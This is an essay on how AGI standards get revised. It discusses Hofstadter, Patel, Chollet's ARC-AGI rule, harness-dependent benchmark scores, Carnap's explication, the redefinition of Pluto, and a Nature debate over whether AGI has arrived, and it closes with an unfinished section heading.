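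Hofstadter changed his mind after the first match, more than a year before Kasparov lost the second. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that one can play chess without deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings.

In 1979 Hofstadter claimed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. This turned out to be false when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without being generally intelligent. Hofstadter judged that it lacked general intelligence because it plainly did nothing but play chess, not because it had succeeded at chess. He had learned something about chess, and his standard for general intelligence stayed the same. He had described a generally intelligent program as one that could choose to talk about poetry,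 and Deep Blue would have failed that standard in 1979 too.

People who show the AI effect conclude from a machine's success at a task, without independent evidence, that the task never needed intelligence. They could therefore dismiss even a machine that could both play chess and discuss Keats.

Deep Blue is weaker evidence for the further claim that chess takes no intelligence at all. A few days after the 1997 match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in the New York Times that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He and Hofstadter could agree about everything Deep Blue did, but they disagreed about whether searching through millions of positions counts as thinking. Deep Blue's inability to do other tasks doesn't settle that question.

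### Patel's case for shifting the goalposts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many of the leading people in AI, has defended a similar change of mind about AGI. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, grants that people who are optimistic about AI are often right to accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, but argues that some of this movement is justified. His argument has roughly these steps:

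1. In 2020, Patel would have been certain that a system like Gemini 3, Google's newest model when he wrote, could automate half of knowledge work.
2. AI companies have solved the problems that he and others thought stood between them and AGI, namely general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning.
3. AGI means something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely.
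4. No existing system can do that.
5. So solving those problems was not sufficient for AGI, and there is more to intelligence and to work than Patel had realised.

Patel supports the fourth step by pointing to AI companies' revenue. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would spend trillions on machines that could replace them. He estimated that the companies' revenue fell short by a factor of about 10,000. His figure is rough, but a factor of 1,000 would support the argument nearly as well.

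Patel also tries to explain why the old tests misled people. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this missed the point, because her job consists of many such tasks, which depend on how her laboratory prepares its slides and may change from day to day. It isn't worth building a training process for each of them, and a human employee doesn't need one. A model could pass every test of image recognition and still be unable to take over her job, because the tests don't measure the ability to learn on the job.

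Without an explanation, "there must be more to intelligence" is hard to distinguish from an excuse. Patel names a missing ability and says why it should matter for jobs, so others can check whether he is right.

Patel says he was wrong to think that solving certain problems would be enough for AGI, which is a discovery, but also that his "previous definition of AGI was too narrow", which sounds like a redefinition. His argument works only if he made a discovery. If AGI had simply meant a system with understanding, few-shot learning and reasoning, the revenue figures would show that AGI earns less than he expected, not that it has yet to arrive.

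Revenue is also a proxy that could mislead. If several companies sold equally good AI workers, competition might push prices so low that the companies earned little even after automating most office work. This had not happened by 2025, when people still did most of it. But anyone who uses Patel's argument in future should consider both which jobs AI does and how much AI companies earn.

Patel expected this to happen again. He predicted that by 2030 models would have made significant progress on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars. He would then say that they still weren't AGI and needed something else. Someone who expects this can't also believe that continual learning is all that's missing. Solving three problems that were each supposed to be enough for AGI didn't produce it, so it makes sense to start with much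 less confidence that solving the fourth will.

### The update in numbers

We can use invented numbers to see how far such a discovery should change someone's beliefs. Suppose Maya is 80% confident that any system able to pass a certain test can do most knowledge work. A system passes, but some years later people still do most of that work.

Maya has to ask how likely this outcome was on each hypothesis. If passing the test really does suffice, she thinks firms would almost certainly have automated the work by now, so she gives the outcome a probability of only 0.05. If passing doesn't suffice, she gives it 0.90. (She doesn't give it 1, because the system might have had the other necessary abilities by luck.) Bayes' theorem then gives her new confidence that the test suffices:

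(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 0.18

Maya's confidence falls from 80% to 18% because she has changed her mind about how the test relates to the work. She hasn't moved any goalposts, since "most knowledge work" means the same thing in both figures.

Her colleague Leo starts from the same 80% but thinks that firms adopt new technology slowly. Even if the system could do the work, he says, there was a 60% chance that people would still be doing most of it. His calculation is:

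(0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.48 / 0.66 ≈ 0.73

Leo has seen the same test result and the same full offices, but his confidence falls only to 73%. With the other numbers fixed, a person's confidence ends up below 50% only if they put the chance of such a delay under 22.5%. The size of the change should also depend on how much time has passed. A week after a system passes the test, nobody expects firms to have automated anything, so full offices are almost equally likely on both hypotheses, and neither Maya nor Leo should change their confidence much.

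Patel firmly agrees with Maya, and calls the appeal to slow adoption "cope". He argues that a machine with human abilities would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start another without the risk of a bad hire. He also repeats the researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled and enterprising immigrants join a new economy immediately, and that AGI could do whatever they do.

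These are good reasons to expect faster adoption than for electricity or computers, but they don't justify lowering the number to 0.05. Immigrants join an economy that already has contracts, professional licences and insurance for human workers. A hospital may be unable to let a machine sign a prescription even if the machine never makes a mistake. Maya and Leo could make progress by looking at work without these barriers. If machines that pass the test still don't take over there, slow adoption is a poor explanation.

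### What Patel took back

In December 2025 Patel expected AGI within "the next decade or two". Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He now expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

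AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where machines have advanced fastest, because researchers can measure whether a new method trains a better model without needing a deep theory of why.

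This reverses an important part of the earlier essay, in which Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build AGI. He now expects systems with such gaps to do most of that work. His prediction that he would still be saying "not AGI yet" in 2030 doesn't fit the new forecast either.

But Patel still doesn't consider existing systems AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), he calls GPT-6 "narrow intelligence" and says it "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He says anyone who thinks it can automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong". Hofstadter made the same argument about Deep Blue, though chess is a much easier test than the Millennium Prize problems. Patel has changed when he expects human-level machines, but he hasn't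 lowered the standard they have to meet, and he still doesn't trust the old tests.

### Chollet's rule

So far, people have given up a test after a machine passed it. In December 2024 François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this rule, people should expect to give up tests as machines pass them.

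Because the rule covers all possible tasks, a single task that people find easy and AI systems fail is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. If the systems later pass that task, there may still be others they fail, so a designer who answers each success with a new test is doing what the rule requires.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the latest version of the puzzles, says that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". The gap changes as AI improves, but this does not move the goalposts. The paper counts a system as AGI if it can learn everything that people can learn, just as efficiently, and no version of the test changes that definition.

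In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. AI systems took four years to go from 0% to 5%, according to Chollet (2024), before OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but required more steps of reasoning, so an average task took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A system scores well only if it uses about as few moves as people do, so it can't succeed by trying everything.

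| Version | Earlier AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% to 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best competition entry, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The competition result for 2026 comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

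A test can also become a worse sign over time. The driving test, for example, might have been perfectly good before the robot memorised the route. The Foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles similar to those in the first two versions of ARC-AGI, so the models no longer had to adapt to anything new. The puzzles represent each colour by a number, and the Foundation's prompt to Google's Gemini 3 gave the numbers without saying which colours they stood for or mentioning ARC-AGI. Yet Gemini's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which correctly matched the colours to their numbers. This suggests that the model had seen many ARC puzzles before, though it doesn't show how much they helped.

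Chollet's rule is vague about what counts as "easy" for people and "hard" for machines. It is also difficult to establish that tasks of this kind are impossible to create, since a failure to find any may show only that the designers ran out of ideas. The rule is also very strict. Taken literally, one odd task that people find easy and machines can't do, such as smelling whether milk has gone off, would be enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived, even if machines did everything else better than we do. This makes "AGI" an absolute term like "flat", which a single exception rules out. People who define AGI by most cognitive tasks, or most paid work, have no reason to accept the rule.

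### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 raise a different problem, because the score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day of Astra's release, reports results for two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

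Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, so part of the improvement came from the software rather than the new model. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. Constantin also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, far more than with maximum effort on the standard harness.

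The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. But human players remember what they were thinking on the previous move, and a test that doesn't let a model do the same may underestimate its ability. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made this criticism of Sol's results. In one game, no leading model got past the first of six levels with the standard harness, while Sol solved all six when it could retain its reasoning.

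Chollet's rule leaves open whether "AI" means the model alone or the model with its software. The Foundation's definition refers to a *system*, which suggests that general-purpose memory should count, since users benefit from it on any task. A program written specially for these games should not count, because its programmer would have done some of the adapting. Using the standard score to judge Sol and the adapter score to judge Astra, or the reverse, would change the standard without changing the definition. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels.

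Astra did remarkably well by either score, and it needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that saturating the test, or scoring so high that there is little left to measure, would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It explained that the games are small and their rules never vary, unlike the open-ended problems of the real world. Because the warning came before the result, ARC Prize can't fairly be accused of inventing it to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

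The next version may test whether the rule stays fixed. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and aim it at the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Some invention is easy for people, as when children make up a game with whatever is in the room, but most people never have an original scientific idea. If ARC-AGI-4 requires that sort of invention, a machine could fail it without showing that anything easy for people is still hard for AI. Anyone who then cited the failure as proof that AGI hadn't arrived would have changed the rule as well as the test.

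### Easy questions

Marcus responded to Astra's results by asking how robust its abilities are. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the ARC result impressive but not proof of AGI, and suspected the model would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses using much simpler questions. They wrote 544 that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Each group started from a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd.

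The researchers then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

These tasks are "hard for AI" in the sense that models may not get them right every time, but not in the ordinary sense, since a model can answer 97% of the questions correctly. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison would require the same consistency from them. The researchers selected questions that models had failed, so the results can't be used to estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They do show that in November 2026 people could still write easy questions that the best models sometimes got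 wrong.

Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure the most a model can do, its ceiling, and hide what it can do every time, its floor. That would help explain why passing a hard test is a weaker sign that a system can do a job than people expected. Suppose a job has fifty steps and a system gets each one right 97% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will finish the job without a mistake only about 22% of the time. The system can't yet do that job, so a firm that refuses to hand it over isn't being slow to adopt a capable machine. If most firms are holding back for that reason, Leo's 0.60 is too high, and his confidence in the test should fall closer to Maya's.

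## Redefinition, open and ad hoc

Maya and Leo changed their minds about a test, but not about what "most knowledge work" means. Sometimes people change the definition itself because the old one no longer suits their purpose. They may have good reasons, but someone who has just lost an argument could propose the same new definition, word for word. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at how and why the person made the change.

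### Explication

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how scientists replace an everyday concept with a more exact one, a process he called explication. One of his examples was "fish". People once used the word for almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that leaves whales out, because the animals it covers have much more in common. On Carnap's account, the zoologists had adopted a more useful concept rather than corrected a mistake by earlier speakers.

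Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. He also wanted it to be exact, fruitful (useful for stating many general laws) and as simple as the other requirements allow. He thought a replacement could be more or less satisfactory by these standards, but that asking whether it was true made little sense.

Philosophers call the wider project of assessing and improving concepts "conceptual engineering." Aguilera Briones applies it to AGI, and proposes asking what a concept of AGI would have to do instead of what "AGI" really means. The answer depends on who needs the concept. A regulator needs a definition that outsiders can check, whereas a cognitive scientist might accept one that is hard to check if it picks out an interesting kind of mind.

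The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that someone who replaces a concept changes the subject. If a person asked in 2015 when machines would match human beings, a 2026 definition of AGI based on company profits does not answer the question. Carnap's followers can accept this if they announce the replacement and treat the old question as separate.

### How Pluto stopped being a planet

Astronomers redefined "planet" in public and on a known date. The International Astronomical Union spent two years on a draft definition, dated 16 August 2006, that would have given the solar system 12 planets, including Pluto and the asteroid Ceres. Eight days later in Prague, its members passed a different definition, which left eight. A planet now has to orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition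 because it orbits among many other icy bodies.

The resolution's stated reason was that new observations were changing astronomers' understanding of planetary systems and that names should reflect this. The question had become urgent in 2005, when astronomers announced an object, now called Eris, that they believed to be slightly larger than Pluto. They had to either accept Eris as a tenth planet or explain why Pluto was a planet and Eris wasn't, until the new rule put both in the same category.

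The vote changed how Pluto was classified, not what was known about it. Members of the International Astronomical Union made Pluto the prototype of a new class of objects by 237 votes to 157, and rejected a proposal to define "Plutonian objects" by 186 to 183. Ekers (2006), the union's president, wrote in *IAU Planet Definition Committee* that no national or international law could enforce such decisions. People who still call Pluto a planet are using the older concept.

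The IAU's definition of "planet" requires an object to orbit the Sun, so it doesn't cover planets that orbit other stars. Its phrase "nearly round" is also vague enough that the IAU promised a procedure for borderline objects. But anyone can see what changed, so critics can argue about whether it was an improvement.

The vote also didn't change what earlier predictions meant. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that astronomers would find a tenth planet within ten years. After the discovery of Eris, the forecaster could reasonably claim to have been right, given how people used "planet" in 2000. A careless reader in 2010 who looked up the number of planets and found eight would mark the prediction wrong.

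### Arguing about how to use a word

The astronomers knew they were voting on a definition. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people often argue about what a word should mean without noticing. In these arguments, which they call metalinguistic negotiations, each speaker recommends a use of the word to the other by using it that way.

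Philosophers have often reasoned that if two people really disagree, they must mean the same thing by their words. R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who calls meek people "good" on an island where people call someone "good" for collecting scalps. The missionary and the islanders clearly disagree, so Hare concluded that they mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference. The speakers may mean different things and still disagree about how "good" should be used. That is worth arguing about because people act on what they call good. In an example from Peter Ludlow, sports fans argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was a great athlete. They agree about how fast Secretariat ran, but not about whether a horse deserves to be called an athlete.

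Plunkett and Sundell don't discuss AGI, but their idea helps with a problem that contextualists faced. If "AGI" has a different content for Ana than for Ben, they seem to be talking past each other. On their account, Ana and Ben can still disagree, because each is recommending a standard that the other rejects. A company and its critics may be doing the same when they accept the same test scores but disagree about whether the system is AGI.

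Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, replies that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Agreement on a word could leave the dispute unresolved. Two people might agree to reserve "AGI" for machines with long-term memory and still disagree about whether schools should replace teachers with the machines they already have. Choosing a definition also can't settle how often a model makes mistakes.

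Some of these arguments may never end. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People use these words to praise something that has many parts, and they disagree about how much each part matters. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use. Aguilera Briones finds several of these features in "intelligence" and expects the dispute over AGI to continue however much evidence accumulates. Gallie also required the rival parties to share an exemplar, an original model of the thing they value. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one, though human beings seem the obvious candidate.

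Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) make a similar point in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Someone who leaves physical tasks out of a definition of AGI has ranked mental skill above physical skill, and someone who counts only economically valuable work has decided that other work matters less.

Even an essentially contested concept has clear cases. People can argue indefinitely about which country is most democratic and still rule out a hereditary dictatorship. And if someone proposed a definition in 2023 that a machine met in 2026, pointing out that the concept is contested does not change the fact that they proposed it.

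### Lines that nobody had drawn

People can also complete a definition they had left unfinished. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane imagines a new worker's first day at an apple-sorting plant. The supervisor picks up an apple 84 mm across and says, "This is a large one." The worker can already see how big the apple is, so the remark teaches them only to count apples of 84 mm or more as large. MacFarlane treats the remark as a proposal to adopt this plan together, which the worker accepts by agreeing. The plan doesn't yet cover an apple of 83 mm, which the supervisor may still count as large or not, and MacFarlane holds that vagueness is this kind of indecision.

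There are often good reasons to stay undecided. College admissions officers may begin with the applicants they are sure to admit or reject, and wait to choose a cut-off score until they have reviewed everyone. If they set the score at the start, they might admit far too many students.

A person can make a plan more definite without changing their mind. Someone who plans to go to Berlin and later decides to take the bus hasn't contradicted the original plan. Similarly, someone who had never considered whether AGI needs long-term memory can decide in 2026 that it does without contradicting an earlier view. But suppose they had said in 2020 that any machine able to pass a bar exam and write software would be AGI. That definition already included machines that can do both but lack long-term memory, so requiring memory now would reverse their earlier decision.

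People seldom write down which cases they have left open, so it is hard to know later. It is also convenient to claim afterwards that a case was undecided.

### Monsters and true Scotsmen

The philosopher of science Karl Popper pointed out that defenders of a theory can always escape a failed prediction by adding an ad hoc assumption or reinterpreting their terms. His example was the Marxist theory of history, which he said had made testable predictions about the coming revolution. When those predictions failed, he argued, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed, which saved the theory but meant that it no longer ruled anything out.

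Popper accepted some attempts to rescue a theory from contrary evidence. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They could test this by working out where to point a telescope, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper also allowed scientists to change their definitions, but held that they then had a new theory and must test it again.

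The philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of how people protect a claim by redefining its terms. In *Proofs and Refutations*, imaginary students discuss Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2

Here V is the number of vertices (corners), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube fits the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then someone describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One student refuses to count this "monster" as a polyhedron. He redefines a polyhedron as a surface instead of a solid, so that the hollow cube becomes two polyhedra, one inside the other. When someone else joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, he changes the definition again. Lakatos called this monster-barring. The students make more progress when they look for the step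 in the proof that fails for the hollow cube, because they then learn which shapes the formula covers and why.

In Antony Flew's example from 1975, a Scotsman reads in the newspaper about a sex crime in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a worse crime by a man from Aberdeen. Instead of admitting he was wrong, he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. His first claim was about people from Scotland, and the man from Aberdeen refuted it. Nobody can refute the second, because he will call anyone who commits such a crime a false Scotsman. People do the same with AI if they say that no machine can write a good poem, then like a poem that a machine wrote and decide it isn't a *real* poem.

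### Five tests

Together these examples suggest five questions to ask when somebody changes a standard for AGI.

1. Is there a reason for the change that is independent of the latest result?
2. Does the person apply the standard equally to humans and to other systems?
3. Do they admit that their earlier claim failed?
4. Does the new standard specify what would meet it?
5. Do clear cases keep their status?

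A result can prompt someone to look for a reason to change a definition without itself being that reason. The discovery of Eris prompted astronomers to redefine "planet", but their rule about clearing an orbit also applies to Mercury and Ceres. Flew's Scotsman can give no reason for excluding the man from Aberdeen except the crime itself. Clever people can usually invent an independent reason after the event, so the reason is more convincing if they published it earlier or if it also has consequences they don't like.

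The second test follows from the way people define AGI. If the standard is human-level ability, it can't include a requirement that most people would fail. Similarly, a company that gives its own model credit for software that stores notes must do the same for a rival's model. But the same standard can require different evidence, since a test that works well on people can work badly on machines.

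Someone who changes their standard for AGI honestly loses little by admitting that the old one failed, as Hofstadter and Patel both did when they gave up their old tests. Without that admission, people may go on trusting a forecaster who keeps getting things wrong. Someone who never made an earlier claim has nothing to admit, so they can't be judged this way.

Tesler's saying fails the fourth test, since no machine can do what machines haven't done yet. A vague standard can still pass. For example, a machine that kept a firm's books for ten years without a serious error would clearly be "as reliable as a careful accountant". The test also applies in reverse to people who say that AGI has arrived. They should be able to describe a failure that would have changed their minds. If they can't, their standard is too loose for anything to count against it.

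A definition that reclassifies clear cases probably describes a different concept. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus uses this argument against a definition that Microsoft and OpenAI had reportedly considered, which equated AGI with $100 billion in profits. He says the iPhone achieved AGI long ago by that definition. People may still reclassify a clear case on purpose, as the zoologists did with whales, but they should then say that they have replaced the concept, rather than claim to have kept the old meaning and moved only its boundary.

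Failing one of these tests doesn't prove bad faith, and a definition that passes them all may still be poor. The worst combination is to fail the first and the fourth, because the person then has no reason for the change except the machine's success, and will be free to make the same change after its next success.

### The case that AGI has arrived

The most prominent academic argument that AGI exists appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four scholars of philosophy, data science and linguistics answered yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026).

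They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Such a system needs breadth (abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes their view that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary". They rely instead on clear cases, such as human beings, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

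They then argued that if "a human" means a combination of the best experts in every field, no actual person qualifies. They concluded that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability. Critics who demand these things of a machine hold it to a higher standard than they hold people.

In the University of California's account of the article, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, supported by a test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people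 with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They argued that we can't look inside other people's heads either, so we judge them by what they say and do.

Most of the article answers objections, usually by pointing to an intelligent being with the same limitation. Models make things up, but people also have false memories. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Models learn from far more examples than children do, but a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed one. Like the Oracle of Delphi, models act only when someone asks them to.

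Chen and colleagues also objected to the method of some critics, who say that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail at anything new. When the models succeed, these critics predict failure at something slightly harder. Chen and colleagues argued that a hypothesis revised in this way after each success is dogmatic and no longer a serious scientific theory.

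### The reply

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short response in *Nature* and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that the people announcing AGI are the ones who have moved the goalposts.

They argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition and Goertzel's work, and say that this understanding stayed broadly stable for many years. As commercial incentives grew, some people began to equate AGI with high scores on benchmarks and others with economically useful work. Both definitions drop the generality that the "G" stands for. Marcus had already made the point about economic work in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, noting that a company could replace every job with a separate specialised system and still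 have nothing general.

The co-authors then argue that benchmarks are weak evidence of generality. A benchmark isolates one skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train for it. A program called Eugene Goostman was reported to have passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. They also find little sign of general intelligence in the economy, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

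Their last argument is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In one experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. But the verdicts alone didn't show that when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still answered confidently.

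The reply's discussion of mathematics is out of date. In February the co-authors could describe AI's solutions to some of Paul Erdős's problems as rapid search and recombination of known techniques, and point out that some of the problems were obscure. By September AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is well known and difficult. That weakens the claim that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, though it doesn't address the co-authors' complaint about reliability in ordinary work.

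### Other replies

Several philosophers objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, imagined a look-up table that lists a suitable answer to every possible question. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin also denied that judging people and machines differently is biased. We know that other people have brains like ours, so when they talk sensibly we have good reason to think they are doing what we do, a reason we lack with a computer. This is a fair defence against the charge of double standards, because Maudlin holds people and machines to the same standard and asks only for different evidence.

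Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers designed language models to produce the signs we use to detect thought, so judging the models by those signs is circular. This argument is stronger for conversation than for mathematics. A machine can imitate the style of a proof, but a proof that a computer has checked is correct regardless of what the machine was designed to imitate.

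In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another. He thinks computers only simulate this, much as stage magicians simulate magic, so no performance, however good, could show that a machine is intelligent. Feser is not moving the goalposts, since his conception of intelligence is a traditional one that long predates computers. But because his verdict does not depend on performance, we cannot infer from it what a machine will be able to do.

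Other writers thought the question was unclear. *Turing cycles*, a blog post, objected that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that people adopted for something beyond ordinary AI and often use for superintelligence. The post answered the question in their title with yes in one sense and no in another. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, mostly agreed with Chen and colleagues but coined a new label, "AjoGI", for systems that match experts at many tasks and fail at others. Duraisamy also admitted having been wrong to call AGI a distraction. The new label is a clear case of open redefinition, because readers told that AjoGI has arrived are unlikely to think that an older prediction about AGI has come true.

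### Applying the tests

| Test | Chen and colleagues: AGI is here | Quattrociocchi and colleagues: it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reason | Passes: no individual person is perfect or universal | Passes: Marcus published his definition in 2023 |
| Equal application | Mostly passes, but treats physical tasks inconsistently | Doubtful: some of Marcus's tasks are beyond most people |
| Earlier claim admitted | Does not arise | Partly open: the remarks on mathematics need correcting |
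| Says what would meet it, or count against it | Weak | Strong for Marcus's tasks, weak for the demand about process |
| Clear cases | Passes: humans qualify and calculators don't | Passes, unless every task is compulsory |

Equal treatment is the main strength of the *Nature* article, but Daniel Story pointed out a gap in it on Daily Nous. The article defines AGI by the tasks that humans can do, then calls it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve moving a body. Openly restricting the definition to tasks that people can do at a computer, as many others have done, could fix this.

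Their answers to objections are harder to defend under the fourth test. Each is reasonable alone, since an intelligent being could have false memories, learn slowly, or lack a body. But if they can excuse every shortcoming by finding some intelligent being that shares it, it's hard to see which failures would count against the claim. Hawking lacked movement, but as Will Conner pointed out on Daily Nous, he had a body and pursued goals of his own. A single example doesn't show that a system could have all these shortcomings at once and still have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues needed to say how many shortcomings would rule it out.

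Marcus does better here. In May 2023 he defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's or better, and by his account Goertzel and Legg both approved. Around the same time he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis offered Elon Musk a bet. A machine would have to follow the plot of a film or novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and convert mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. These tasks specify what would meet the standard, and Marcus wrote them down before the models of 2026 existed. However, few people could convert an arbitrary proof, so if a machine had to pass every task, it would have to do more than almost any human can.

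The appeal to the original definition is weaker than it looks. Gubrud, who used the term first, defined it partly by the work a machine could take over, which is closer to OpenAI's economic definition than to Marcus's. Legg and Hutter did stress a wide range of environments, but they ignored how an agent succeeded. So the definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite does not require a particular kind of process. They could reply that the process matters because it helps predict how a machine will behave in new situations, but that would make the process evidence about generality, which good enough results in new situations could outweigh.

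The charge of dogmatism fits only some sceptics. Someone who predicts that language models can never solve new problems, then replaces "new" with "newer" after every success, is doing what Flew's Scotsman did. Someone who has required human reliability since 2023 isn't retreating when they point out that machines still lack it. They may cite different failures each year, because developers fix the old ones, but their requirement hasn't changed. We can tell these sceptics apart only by reading what they wrote earlier.

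Without an agreed standard, neither a sceptic's list of failures nor an enthusiast's list of successes can decide the matter, even if every item is accurate. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's website, argues that a machine's odd errors do not by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellence at one kind of task doesn't show broad ability.

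### Who gains from each verdict

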